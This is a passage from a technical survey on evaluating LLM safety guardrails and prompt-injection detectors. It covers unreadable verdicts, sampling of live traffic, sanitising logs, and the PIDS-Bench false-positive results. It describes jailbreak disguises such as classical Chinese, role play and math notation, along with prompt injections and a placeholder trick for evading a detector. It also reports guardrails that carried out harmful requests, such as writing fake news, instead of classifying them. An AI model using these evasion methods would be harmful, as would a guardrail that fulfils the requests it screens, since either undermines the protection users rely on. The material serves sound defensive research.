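In the worked example, 11% of all answers are unreadable, but the rate is 20% for attacks and 2% for benign messages. If those two rates were swapped, the overall rate would still be 11%, but blocking unreadable answers would push the false-positive rate above 20%. In live traffic with one attack per thousand messages, the original rates would give an overall parsing error rate of about 2%, so monitoring that figure wouldn't reveal that a fifth of attacks had no readable verdict.

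A gap like this is realistic. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B flagged 49.9% of the attacks and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so had no readable verdict. On benign prompts it passed 65.7% and blocked 25.7%, which leaves about 9% without a readable verdict. One of Young's charts gives the same model a miss rate of 51%, apparently because every attack without a correct verdict counts as a miss. If only the allowed attacks count, the miss rate is 12.5%.

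The cause of an error matters too, because each cause needs a different repair. The 110 unreadable answers in the worked example might break down like this:

| Cause | Attacks | Benign messages |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the wrong format | 10 | 6 |
| Answer cut off before the verdict | 30 | 3 |
| Refusal to judge the message | 35 | 0 |
| Answer to the user's request | 25 | 1 |

Here a better parser could recover only 16 answers. The other 94 contain no verdict to find.

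**Format errors** reveal the least about a guardrail's judgement, but there can be many of them. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tested a language model as a grader with a parser that accepted only bare JSON. The parser rejected 211 of 612 replies because the model had wrapped its JSON in Markdown formatting. It rejected 61% of replies under one version of the grading criteria and 8% under a stricter version. Sometimes the format rule is stricter than the task needs. *AdaGuard* has to list the rules that a message breaks, and its evaluation counts a correct list in the wrong order as invalid.

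**Truncation.** Leong measured how many tokens OpenAI's o3, now an old model, needed to return a score. With a limit of 100 tokens, o3 returned a score for 45% of the attacks, compared with nearly 100% of simple benign questions, as estimated from Leong's fitted curve. The attacks had machine-generated strings of characters attached, so the difference may come from their length or odd form rather than their harmful content. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 returned a score for all 100 messages in a further test. A token limit tested only on benign messages may therefore be too low for attacks.

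A refusal usually means that the model or its provider found the message harmful. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, counts a block by a provider's own filter as a verdict of "harmful", so a block on a benign prompt is a false positive. Other responses without a verdict don't count towards the score. Of 19 systems tested on jailbreaks and injections, 13 left some prompts unclassified, and *BELLS-O* lists separately how many of those prompts were benign.

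A guardrail built on a chat model may carry out the user's request instead of classifying it. In Young's tests, this happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. For example, the Granite model wrote a sample fake news article when asked for one. Young found these cases by automatically searching for long conversational answers and checked only a sample by hand. The prompt template may also matter, since 13% to 21% of Nemotron's answers were unreadable in a separate test of seven templates.

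This last failure is more serious than a formatting error, because a system that passes the guardrail's explanation to the main assistant could also pass on the harmful content. If the program that reads the verdict ignores the rest of the text, the content goes no further.

### Constrained output, label probabilities and retries

Constrained output prevents format errors. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *RePolicy* does this with WildGuard, which must give three yes-or-no answers, so it can write only eight combinations.

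*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that restricting a model to a set of permitted answers can't lower its expected accuracy if the correct answer is in the set. This condition always holds for a guardrail that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose that for an attack, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, "safe" 0.1 and all other outputs 0.4. The constraint raises the probability of the correct verdict from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

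The proof counts an invalid answer as wrong, but a service that blocks every message whose verdict it can't read would still stop an attack. Suppose a guardrail is about to answer the user's request instead of classifying it, and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, "safe" 0.03 and everything else 0.95. Without the constraint, its answer would almost certainly be unreadable, and the service would block the message. The constraint raises the probability of "safe" to 0.6. The parsing error rate falls to zero, but an attack that the service would have blocked now probably gets through. The probability sum used by Zhang and colleagues would reveal the problem, because "safe" and "unsafe" total only 0.05 before the constraint applies.

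Forcing a model to answer after its reasoning is cut off has a similar drawback, because a parsing error rate of zero then doesn't mean that the model finished its reasoning. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of general language tasks, Qwen3.6-Plus had no invalid outputs, partly because the system made it give a final answer when its reasoning budget ran out. The study counted overlong outputs from other models as invalid and excluded them from the comparison.

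Constraints can also slow models down. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that they made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on school maths problems. Constraining a one-word verdict should add much less time, but that experiment didn't test this.

Using label probabilities avoids parsing text and provides a score, so an operator can choose a threshold. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) tested three ways of extracting such scores from safety classifiers like Llama Guard, which otherwise give only a written label. They found that token probabilities made the classifiers' confidence easier to interpret and more reliable, although their test data was synthetic. Not every commercial service provides these probabilities. If a guardrail writes an explanation before its verdict, the output can also still be cut off before the verdict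 appears.

Retries need no access to the model's internals, but they help only if something changes between attempts. Many evaluations make a model always choose its most likely token, so a second run will normally produce the same unreadable answer. Some failures persist even when attempts vary. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) retried unreadable answers from groups of language models. In the conditions it kept, the average share of answers still missing was between 0% and 3.2%, but in one trial it was 37.9%.

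Retries also change what the evaluation measures. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* rejects them because a retry that forces the correct format would test a different system from the one specified. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) doesn't retry an unreadable judgement either. It searches the text for one of the permitted labels and counts the case as a safety failure if it finds none.

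None of these works compares all three remedies on the same guardrail, so there's no good evidence for a single best choice. If the program can read token probabilities, it's probably most informative to constrain the output and record the label probabilities from before the constraint. Retries make sense in a test only if the live service also retries, with the same limit on attempts and the same decision when the last attempt fails.

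## OpenAI, ToxicChat and Sangfor: sampling conversations from live services

Capital One used a language model to write its legitimate messages. OpenAI, ToxicChat and the Chinese technology company Sangfor instead took messages from live services, and had to choose a small share of the traffic for people to label. Random sampling finds few attacks. Choosing messages by a model's scores or mistakes finds more, but can bias the test set for or against that model. An operator can also count blocks on unlabelled live traffic, as Anthropic has done, but needs labels to identify the attacks that were missed.

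### OpenAI: searching production traffic for rare cases

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier from messages handled by its live services. The classifier detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It doesn't detect jailbreaks, but the sampling problem is the same. In a random sample, 0.09% of messages involved self-harm and 0.03% contained hateful threats. To find 100 hateful threats at that rate, an evaluator would have to label about 333,000 messages.

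The team drew a large random pool, masked personal details and ran the current classifier over it. They then chose messages for annotators in three ways. Some were chosen at random, so that part of the data still reflected ordinary traffic. Others came from messages that scored above a threshold, and the rest were those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This is active learning, in which a model's output helps determine its next training examples.

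In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 messages each, roughly 40% of the messages selected by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. Active learning raised the share with hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%, but at that rate, finding 100 examples would still require labeling about 15,000 messages.

OpenAI used these messages for training. As a test set, they would overstate the classifier's recall, because a harmful message that it confidently scores near zero can enter only through the random part. If the classifier confidently passes 30 of every 100 harmful messages, selection by score leaves those 30 out, and the evaluator measures recall only on the other 70. The evaluator can use the random part to correct for this by recording which method picked each message and weighting the results to match.

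Markov and colleagues also measured how well other data could substitute for production traffic. They trained classifiers on three progressively larger mixtures of data and tested each classifier on production messages. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of positive examples for a random one.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from production |
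|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic batch was larger than the production batch but helped much less, so the amount of data can't explain the jump in the last column. The synthetic batch also made detection of graphic violence worse. Markov and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the form of the texts. Production messages were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate, while the public texts were short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter.

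The team also used synthetic data. When it had almost no self-harm examples, it generated the first ones with GPT-3. It also filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object like a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor the mention of a group is hateful by itself.

The classifier also learned to give high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. This kind of shortcut could have raised scores on Capital One's test.

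For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI did not release its production test set. The set it published instead contains text written by models and web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers still compare guardrails on this set, which contains none of OpenAI's traffic despite being called "OpenAI Moderation".

### ToxicChat: two weeks of a public demo

ToxicChat consists of messages people sent to a demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled messages from 30 March to 12 April 2023 and kept only the first message of each conversation. They removed non-English messages and any with fewer than three words. The second filter discards very short inputs, which were common in the Danish search logs.

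To save work, the team ran the first 7,599 messages through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. It scored 4,668 below about 0.037, and the team recorded these as non-toxic without labelling them by hand. People labelled the other 2,931, plus 2,756 that the team added later to enlarge the test set. In a trial, this filter would have missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, which the team considered acceptable. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

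ToxicChat has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are labelled toxic and 1.75% are separately labelled as jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues split the messages in half for training and testing, and calculated scores only on those labelled by people. They expected the other messages to make little difference. That is reasonable for recall, but leaving out the easiest legitimate messages raises both the share of toxic messages and the false-positive rate.

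| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.206 | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.053 | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 0.116 | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.346 | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.721 | 83.5% |

The first four classifiers learned mainly from social media and other online comments. Their jailbreak percentages are consistent with a test set containing 86 jailbreaks, which would mean Perspective caught one. HateBERT did worse than a classifier that flags everything. Such a classifier would have an F1 score of 0.133 if 7.1% of messages were toxic, and a higher score if the toxic share among the hand-labelled messages is higher. OpenAI's classifier failed in the opposite way, raising few false alarms but missing nearly nine in ten toxic messages.

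RoBERTa, a small general-purpose language model, scored 0.721 after training on ToxicChat's training half, but only 0.427 after training on six older toxicity collections combined. This matches OpenAI's finding that examples from the same service are hard to replace.

ToxicChat probably has a higher share of toxic messages than most products would see, because it contains only opening messages from a chatbot demo. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a related site where people compare models. It describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, with more adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

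### Where guardrails stand on both sets in 2026

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own guardrail, gives F1 scores on both sets, including for guardrails released in 2025 such as Qwen3Guard.

| Guardrail | OpenAI Moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.735 | 0.513 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 0.810 | 0.756 |
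| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 0.741 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 0.874 | 0.845 |

Sangfor's researchers measured 0.683 for the 8B Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI set, close to the 0.688 here, so at least that baseline looks fair. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) used an updated version of ToxicChat, on which OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.614 and ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier trained on ToxicChat, scored 0.822. OpenAI's service had scored 0.206 in 2023, but both the service and the dataset have changed since, so the difference doesn't measure improvement in the service alone. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored only 0.342, which is unsurprising because it looks for jailbreaks and injections, and most toxic messages in the set are neither.

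Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors across their English benchmarks and judged 51.5% to be mislabelled examples. They judged that 77% of the messages labelled harmful that HaloGuard had passed were mislabelled, including a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Only 3% of the messages labelled legitimate that it had flagged were judged to be mislabelled. Correcting the labels raised the smaller HaloGuard model's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

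*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures a conservative lower bound, but the method could only raise the score. The developers judged the labels by their own policy and reviewed only cases where HaloGuard disagreed with the benchmark. If HaloGuard and the benchmark label were both wrong about a message, HaloGuard's verdict still counts as correct. A fair correction would also need to review a random sample of the verdicts that matched the labels.

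### Sangfor: test sets built from a guardrail's mistakes

Sangfor's guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that screens messages for business customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds threats the guardrail misses, generates training data about them and retrains the guardrail. The guardrail's first version, v0, went live on 30 March 2026. Six rounds of retraining, each prompted by a new threat, produced v1 to v6.

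In three of the threats, attackers disguise harmful requests as classical Chinese, role play or mathematical notation. The other three are subjects that the guardrail had not learned to treat as harmful: false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling. Each threat has a test set drawn from live traffic. According to the paper's appendix, the sets combine attacks that the guardrail missed with legitimate messages that it wrongly flagged. Where there were too few wrongly flagged messages, Sangfor's security team wrote borderline but legitimate ones.

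The table gives the size of each set and the F1 scores of five guardrails, including a hypothetical one that flags everything. AdaptiveGuard is a competing guardrail that also retrains itself after release.

| Test set | Harmful | Benign | Flag everything | v0 | v6 | Qwen3Guard 8B | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1,039 | 898 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
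| Territorial claims | 2,034 | 1,795 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Dangerous advice | 128 | 56 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gambling | 357 | 399 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Role play | 1,260 | 643 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 | 497 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Flagging every message gives an F1 of 2 × 357 / (2 × 357 + 399) = 0.64 on the gambling set and 2 × 128 / (2 × 128 + 56) = 0.82 on dangerous advice, where 70% of the messages are harmful. AdaptiveGuard's 0.70 on dangerous advice is worse than flagging everything. Qwen3Guard's 0.78 on mathematical notation is well above what flagging everything would score.

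The first version had its best F1, 0.84, on role play. It caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 66.9% of the legitimate messages, or about 430 of 643. After the role-play round, v5 flagged about 11 of the 643. F1 rose by only 14 points, which greatly understates the improvement for legitimate users.

The F1 of v6 on the dangerous-advice set corresponds to two errors in 184 messages. Only 56 of those messages are benign, which is too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Even a guardrail that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of about 5%.

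The paper gives the set sizes, so readers can check some of its figures. In one role-play experiment, a version trained only on examples that were hard for v0 has a reported F1 of 0.894, identical to its recall. Calculated from the set sizes, that recall and the false-positive rate of 3.1%, F1 is about 0.936. Leaving out easier training examples therefore lowered F1 by about 5 points, rather than the reported 9.

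#### Why a model's own errors make a biased test

Suppose guardrails A and B each catch 800 of 1,000 attacks, and B catches 150 of the 200 that A misses. If an evaluator builds a test set from A's misses, A has a recall of zero and B has a recall of 75%, although both have a recall of 80% on the full set. A test set built from B's misses would reverse the result. Similarly, if the evaluator selects benign messages because A flagged them, A's false-positive rate on those messages is 100%.

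A retrained version of A can also look better than it is, because the test set contains only A's old misses and leaves out any new ones. Suppose the retrained version catches 180 of the 200 old misses but misses 100 of the attacks that A used to catch. Recall rises from zero to 90% on the test set, but only from 80% to 88% on all 1,000 attacks.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, and picked 110 messages that version 005 of OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged. Version 005's recall on the harmful ones would therefore be zero. Its successor, version 006, had an F1 of 0.36, while GPT-4 had 0.71. GPT-4 may well have been the better moderator, but this comparison isn't enough to show it, because version 006 probably missed some of the same kinds of harmful message as version 005, and the messages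 weren't chosen from those GPT-4 had missed.

Sangfor's sets can't consist only of the guardrail's errors, however. If they did, v0 could not have caught 97.4% of the role-play attacks. Nor were the attacks all misses by v4, the version that was live when the role-play round began. Precision can't exceed 1, so F1 is at most 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Rearranging gives

R ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

On the role-play set, v4 had an F1 of 0.873, so it must have caught at least 77.5% of the attacks. Similarly, v0, which was live when the classical Chinese round began, must have caught at least 57% of those attacks. Ming and colleagues don't explain this. The security team may have collected all the traffic related to a threat once it noticed the first misses. The bias is probably weaker than the appendix implies, but its size is unknown.

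Sangfor took three further test sets from published attack methods instead of its own traffic, so they provide a check. They contain only attacks, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect F1, and recall can be calculated directly from each published F1.

| Published attack | Attacks | Recall, v0 | Recall, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 500 | 60% | 89% |
| DeepInception (role play) | 529 | 70% | 94% |
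| LogicBreak (symbolic logic) | 500 | 56% | 86% |

The improvement over v0 is therefore real for all three disguises, although these sets can't measure whether false positives also increased. The size of v6's lead over rivals depends on the test set. For mathematical notation, v6 beats the 8B Qwen3Guard by 0.97 to 0.78 on Sangfor's set, but by only 0.92 to 0.91 on LogicBreak. For classical Chinese, it leads by only 3 points on Sangfor's set but by 33 on CC-BOS. Selection may explain some of these differences. The lack of benign messages may also contribute, since a guardrail isn't penalized for blocking too much when every message is an attack.

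The territorial set mainly measures a difference in policy. One example labelled harmful claims that Chongqing belongs to South Korea and asks whether hot pot there has switched to Korean chilli paste. Sangfor's policy treats the false premise as harmful. The researchers ran each rival with its official prompt, which presumably contains no such rule, so the rivals' low scores don't show that they would fail to apply the rule if an operator added it.

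Sangfor also seems to have used its test sets during development. The system releases a new version only if its F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95. In two rounds, the first attempts had test scores of 0.927 and 0.935, and extra training raised them to 0.967 and 0.984. If those test scores triggered the extra training, the final scores are slightly too high.

### From a log to a labelled message

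Sanitising starts with finding personal details. Fixed patterns can identify most email addresses and phone numbers, but finding names requires a model that uses context. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, recommends testing a filter for personal details on hand-labelled text. A filter with low recall leaves personal details in the data, and one with low precision removes harmless text and may make the data useless.

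Some names should stay in a cleaned transcript. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) gives a model rules for cleaning transcripts of maths tutoring. The model keeps a name only if it has high confidence that the name belongs to, for example, a public figure, a fictional character or a theorem. It removes names from greetings and introductions. It would therefore keep "Morgan" in a word problem but remove it from "Hi, I'm Morgan".

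The next step is to replace what the filter finds. Lin and colleagues replaced emails, phone numbers and addresses with generic placeholders, which preserved the sentence structure. The released version of LMSYS-Chat-1M has numbered placeholders, so "Mary" becomes "NAME_1" and "James" becomes "NAME_2", and a reader can still tell two people apart.

Other tools rewrite the whole message. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reproduces the instructions of one such tool, OpenAnonymity's scrubber. The scrubber removes names, web addresses, passwords and other identifiers, then swaps words and standardises punctuation to disguise the writer's style.

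**Duplicates.** Zheng and colleagues found groups of similar messages in their data that followed a single template and may have come from scripts, but left removing them to later work. If 100 of 2,000 benign messages are copies of one template and the guardrail flags it, that one mistake adds 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. An evaluator can keep one copy and record how often it occurred, because a live service would have blocked all 100. Near copies also need to be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

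**Labels.** Two people should label each message independently. For ToxicChat, two of the researchers read each message that needed a human label, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They didn't use crowd workers because the messages could still contain personal details. They also used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had labelled non-toxic. This may have caught mistakes, but it checked only the non-toxic labels, and it may favour classifiers that tend to agree with GPT-4.

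**Agreement.** In a trial on 720 messages, the four ToxicChat annotators agreed 96.11% of the time. That sounds nearly perfect, but only 7.22% of the messages were toxic. Two people who each picked 7.22% of messages at random would agree on 0.0722² + 0.9278² = 86.6% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.71

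This assumes that 96.11% is the average over pairs of annotators, which Lin and colleagues don't specify. A kappa of 0.71 is good, but annotators could still have disagreed on a fair number of the toxic messages, where each disputed label has a large effect on recall.

OpenAI's team had the same objection to plain agreement. For each category, its auditors checked ten messages that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier thought were probably harmful. The team then calculated the annotators' F1 against the auditors' labels. The first ten reveal the annotators' false alarms, and the second ten reveal harmful messages they missed, except those the classifier also missed.

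The team also looked for errors in labels it had already accepted. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to label the other half. Auditors checked some of the messages where the model's label differed from the accepted one. If more than 30% of the accepted labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabelled every message where the two labels differed.

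Ming and colleagues don't say how they removed personal details or near copies from Sangfor's test sets, or how often two people agreed on a label.

### What sanitising can damage

Placeholders can reveal where a message came from. If an evaluator takes benign messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and attacks from a public collection or a language model, "NAME_1" will appear almost only in benign messages. A guardrail trained on similar data could learn to treat it as a sign of safety, much as OpenAI's classifier learned to treat "#" as a sign of hate. An attacker could then add "NAME_1" to a message to get it past the guardrail. A guardrail trained without such placeholders might instead treat them as suspicious and flag more legitimate messages in the test than in live use. Running the same sanitiser on both classes reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it if real names are more common in one class.

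Replacing names can also remove the information that determines the label. One request in the LMSYS data is for a school essay that mentions "NAME_1 and NAME_2", who may well be historical figures. A request for a speech in the style of NAME_1 could be harmless if the name was Abraham Lincoln's and hateful if it was Adolf Hitler's. The placeholder doesn't give an annotator or a guardrail enough information to distinguish the two cases. ToxicChat also loses context by keeping only the first message of each conversation, because an attack can develop over several turns.

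Attacks that depend on personal data are the hardest to preserve. A stalker's request may contain the victim's name and street, and a prompt injection may tell a model to send a password to a particular web address. OpenAnonymity's scrubber would remove all of these details. The cleaned message might still be recognisable as an attack, but it would no longer be the message that the guardrail has to catch. Replacing the details with invented ones of the same type, such as a made-up street or an unused web address, would keep more of the message's form.

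Cleaning up the text can remove an attack's disguise. Markov and colleagues' classifier had trouble with words whose letters were separated by spaces, a trick that standardising punctuation and spacing could undo. ToxicChat's preprocessing discarded non-ASCII characters as uninformative, although attackers can use unusual characters to hide a request. A tool that swaps unusual words for neutral ones could turn a classical Chinese attack in Sangfor's traffic into a plain request that v0 could already block.

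None of these works runs a guardrail on the same messages before and after sanitising, so the effect on recall and false positives remains unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from *Redakto* (2026), which tested a redaction tool and found that in most cases the cleaned texts were not substantially less useful. But a text can lose the detail that made a guardrail flag it and still be useful for other tasks.

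A company with access to its own raw logs could measure the effect of redaction by running the guardrail on the original and redacted versions of each message. Outside researchers could estimate it roughly with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which marks the conversations that contain redactions. They could fill the placeholders with invented names and count how many verdicts change, separately for harmful and legitimate messages. Even if few verdicts change overall, a large share could change among the rare attacks that depend on a name.

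## PIDS-Bench: high F1 and blocked legitimate prompts

*PIDS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for prompt-injection detectors by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim of Kookmin University, also takes many of its legitimate messages from the chat logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It combines public attack collections, text from a language model and real conversations, and reports separate scores by origin. The best detector tested has an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test split but blocks 31% of a set of legitimate prompts about security.

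### Building the main dataset

The main dataset has 35,000 messages: 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. A little over half are attacks. About half of the attacks come from three public collections of injections. GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by paraphrasing existing attacks, and Shire and Kim call these "template-derived".

The paper says the paraphrases are concentrated in two scarce types of attack, encoded instructions and instructions hidden in tool calls. But those types make up only 19% of all attacks, so most of the paraphrases must carry another label. The labelling rules may explain this, since they assign each attack the first type it matches and check the two scarce types last.

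The 16,637 legitimate messages come mainly from four public collections of instructions and conversations, including Stanford's Alpaca. GPT-4o-mini reworded every message from these collections one to three times. The main dataset therefore contains no legitimate message exactly as its author wrote it.

Paraphrasing could put near copies of the same message in both the training and the test data. Shire and Kim avoid this by keeping each source message and all its variants (a "seed family") in the same split. Capital One's paper doesn't describe this precaution. Even with it, both splits contain messages from the same collections and paraphrases by the same model.

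The published files are frozen, and their checksums let other researchers confirm they are testing on the same messages. The LMSYS licence forbids redistribution, so the release replaces 664 messages with digital fingerprints. A script uses the fingerprints to restore the text from a licensed copy.

### F1 by origin

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main dataset. One is a simple model based on word frequencies, and the other two are the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

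| Detector | Template rows | Real-source rows | Whole test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.966 |

The whole-split score depends on how many template rows the split contains. If an evaluator required an F1 of at least 0.95, the word-frequency model would pass on the whole split and fail on the real-source rows. Shire and Kim therefore treat the real-source score as their main measure on ordinary data. The term "real-source" overstates how real these rows are, because their legitimate messages are still GPT-4o-mini's rewordings.

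The template rows are easier, but the difference in F1 overstates by how much. The published counts imply that 86% of the template rows are attacks, compared with 43% of the real-source rows. Flagging every message would therefore give an F1 of 0.92 on the template rows and 0.60 on the real-source rows. DeBERTa's F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.983 correspond to about 4 errors on 934 template rows and 44 on 2,984 real-source rows, or 0.5% and 1.5%. If it misclassified 1.5% of both attacks and legitimate messages, its F1 would still be about 0.991 on a set with the same share of attacks as the template rows. More than half of the gap between its two scores could therefore come from the share of attacks. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate for each origin would avoid this problem.

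### A stress set of legitimate prompts

The separate hard-benign set contains 1,472 legitimate prompts that share words or structure with injections. Of these, 872 come from public corpora: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. Shire and Kim selected them with a filter for topics such as security, system prompts and instructions. They didn't use any detector's verdicts, so the set doesn't have the bias of Sangfor's tests, which drew partly on mistakes by Sangfor's own guardrail. The other 600 prompts were written to fixed guidelines in eight groups of 75, including security education, policy discussion and harmless role play.

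The table adds four released detectors, run at their default settings. Their false-positive rates on ordinary messages are calculated from the published F1 and recall.

| Detector | F1, test split | FPR, ordinary | FPR, public corpora | FPR, authored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
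| ProtectAI | 0.904 | about 5% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI, from deepset | 0.804 | about 45% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | about 6% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | about 0% | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa flagged about 274 of the 872 public-corpus prompts. One likely reason is that these prompts contain words that are common in attacks. A crude list of keywords and patterns flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign set, but only 3.5% of the attacks in the test split and no ordinary messages. The word-frequency model associates words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" with attacks. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking. Shire and Kim suspect that the two language models learned similar associations, but they didn't test this.

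The paper also argues that training specifically on injections causes the overblocking, because detectors trained this way flag more of the whole hard-benign set than general safety models do. ProtectAI's detector is a counterexample in the public-corpus column, where it has the lowest rate of the seven despite being an injection specialist. Which detector looks best also depends on the prompts, since Llama Guard has the lowest rate on the authored prompts but one of the higher rates among the released detectors on the others.

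Label errors can't explain rates as high as DeBERTa's. Shire and a second annotator, who didn't see the first labels or any detector's verdicts, each checked the same 200 prompts. They agreed on whether a prompt was benign in 199 cases (kappa 0.85). The paper puts the label error rate at 0.5%, but that counts only the one disagreement. Shire also judged three prompts not clearly benign, so about 2% is more realistic. With a sample of 200, the rate could be as high as 5%, which is still far below DeBERTa's 31%. Both annotators were members of the project, and they agreed much less on which prompts were related to security (kappa 0.53).

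The 31% is a result on a stress set and doesn't estimate how many legitimate users the detector would block in a real service. That depends on how often users send such prompts. Suppose DeBERTa flags 1.2% of a service's ordinary messages and 31.4% of its security-related ones:

| Share of legitimate messages like the public-corpus set | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.7% |
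| 20% | 7.3% |

A recipe assistant might be near the top of the table and a help desk for software developers nearer the bottom. On the help desk, most of the blocked prompts would also come from users with security questions.

Other stress sets in the benchmark change the subject or format of the messages. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. It also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate legal texts, though this rate varied widely between training runs. Neither failure is visible in its overall F1 score of 0.889 across the four subjects.

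Format had an even larger effect. DeBERTa flagged 72% of hard benign prompts after a program wrapped them in JSON, the format many software tools use for their output. It flagged 92% when they began with text that looked like a system prompt. That prefix might have made some prompts less clearly benign, and nobody relabelled them.

### No threshold met both targets

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1 for all three of their detectors, but found none that met their targets of an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public-corpus prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The lowest rate in any single training run was 12.3%.

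In one training run, DeBERTa scored 62.8% of the prompts in the hard-benign set at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, with few in between. Most of the wrongly flagged prompts therefore score in the same range as real attacks, and a threshold high enough to pass them also misses attacks.

Ordinary validation data is little help in choosing a threshold here. The threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across DeBERTa's five training runs, while test F1 hardly changed. Few ordinary messages score between those values, so very different thresholds produce nearly the same classifications.

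The negative result depends on the F1 target, which requires a recall of at least 90.5% even with no false positives. In a second analysis, Shire and Kim chose thresholds using the labels of the hard-benign set, which no operator would have. DistilBERT could then meet even a 5% limit on the whole set, but with a recall of only 78.9%. An operator who cared more about blocked users than missed attacks might accept that recall.

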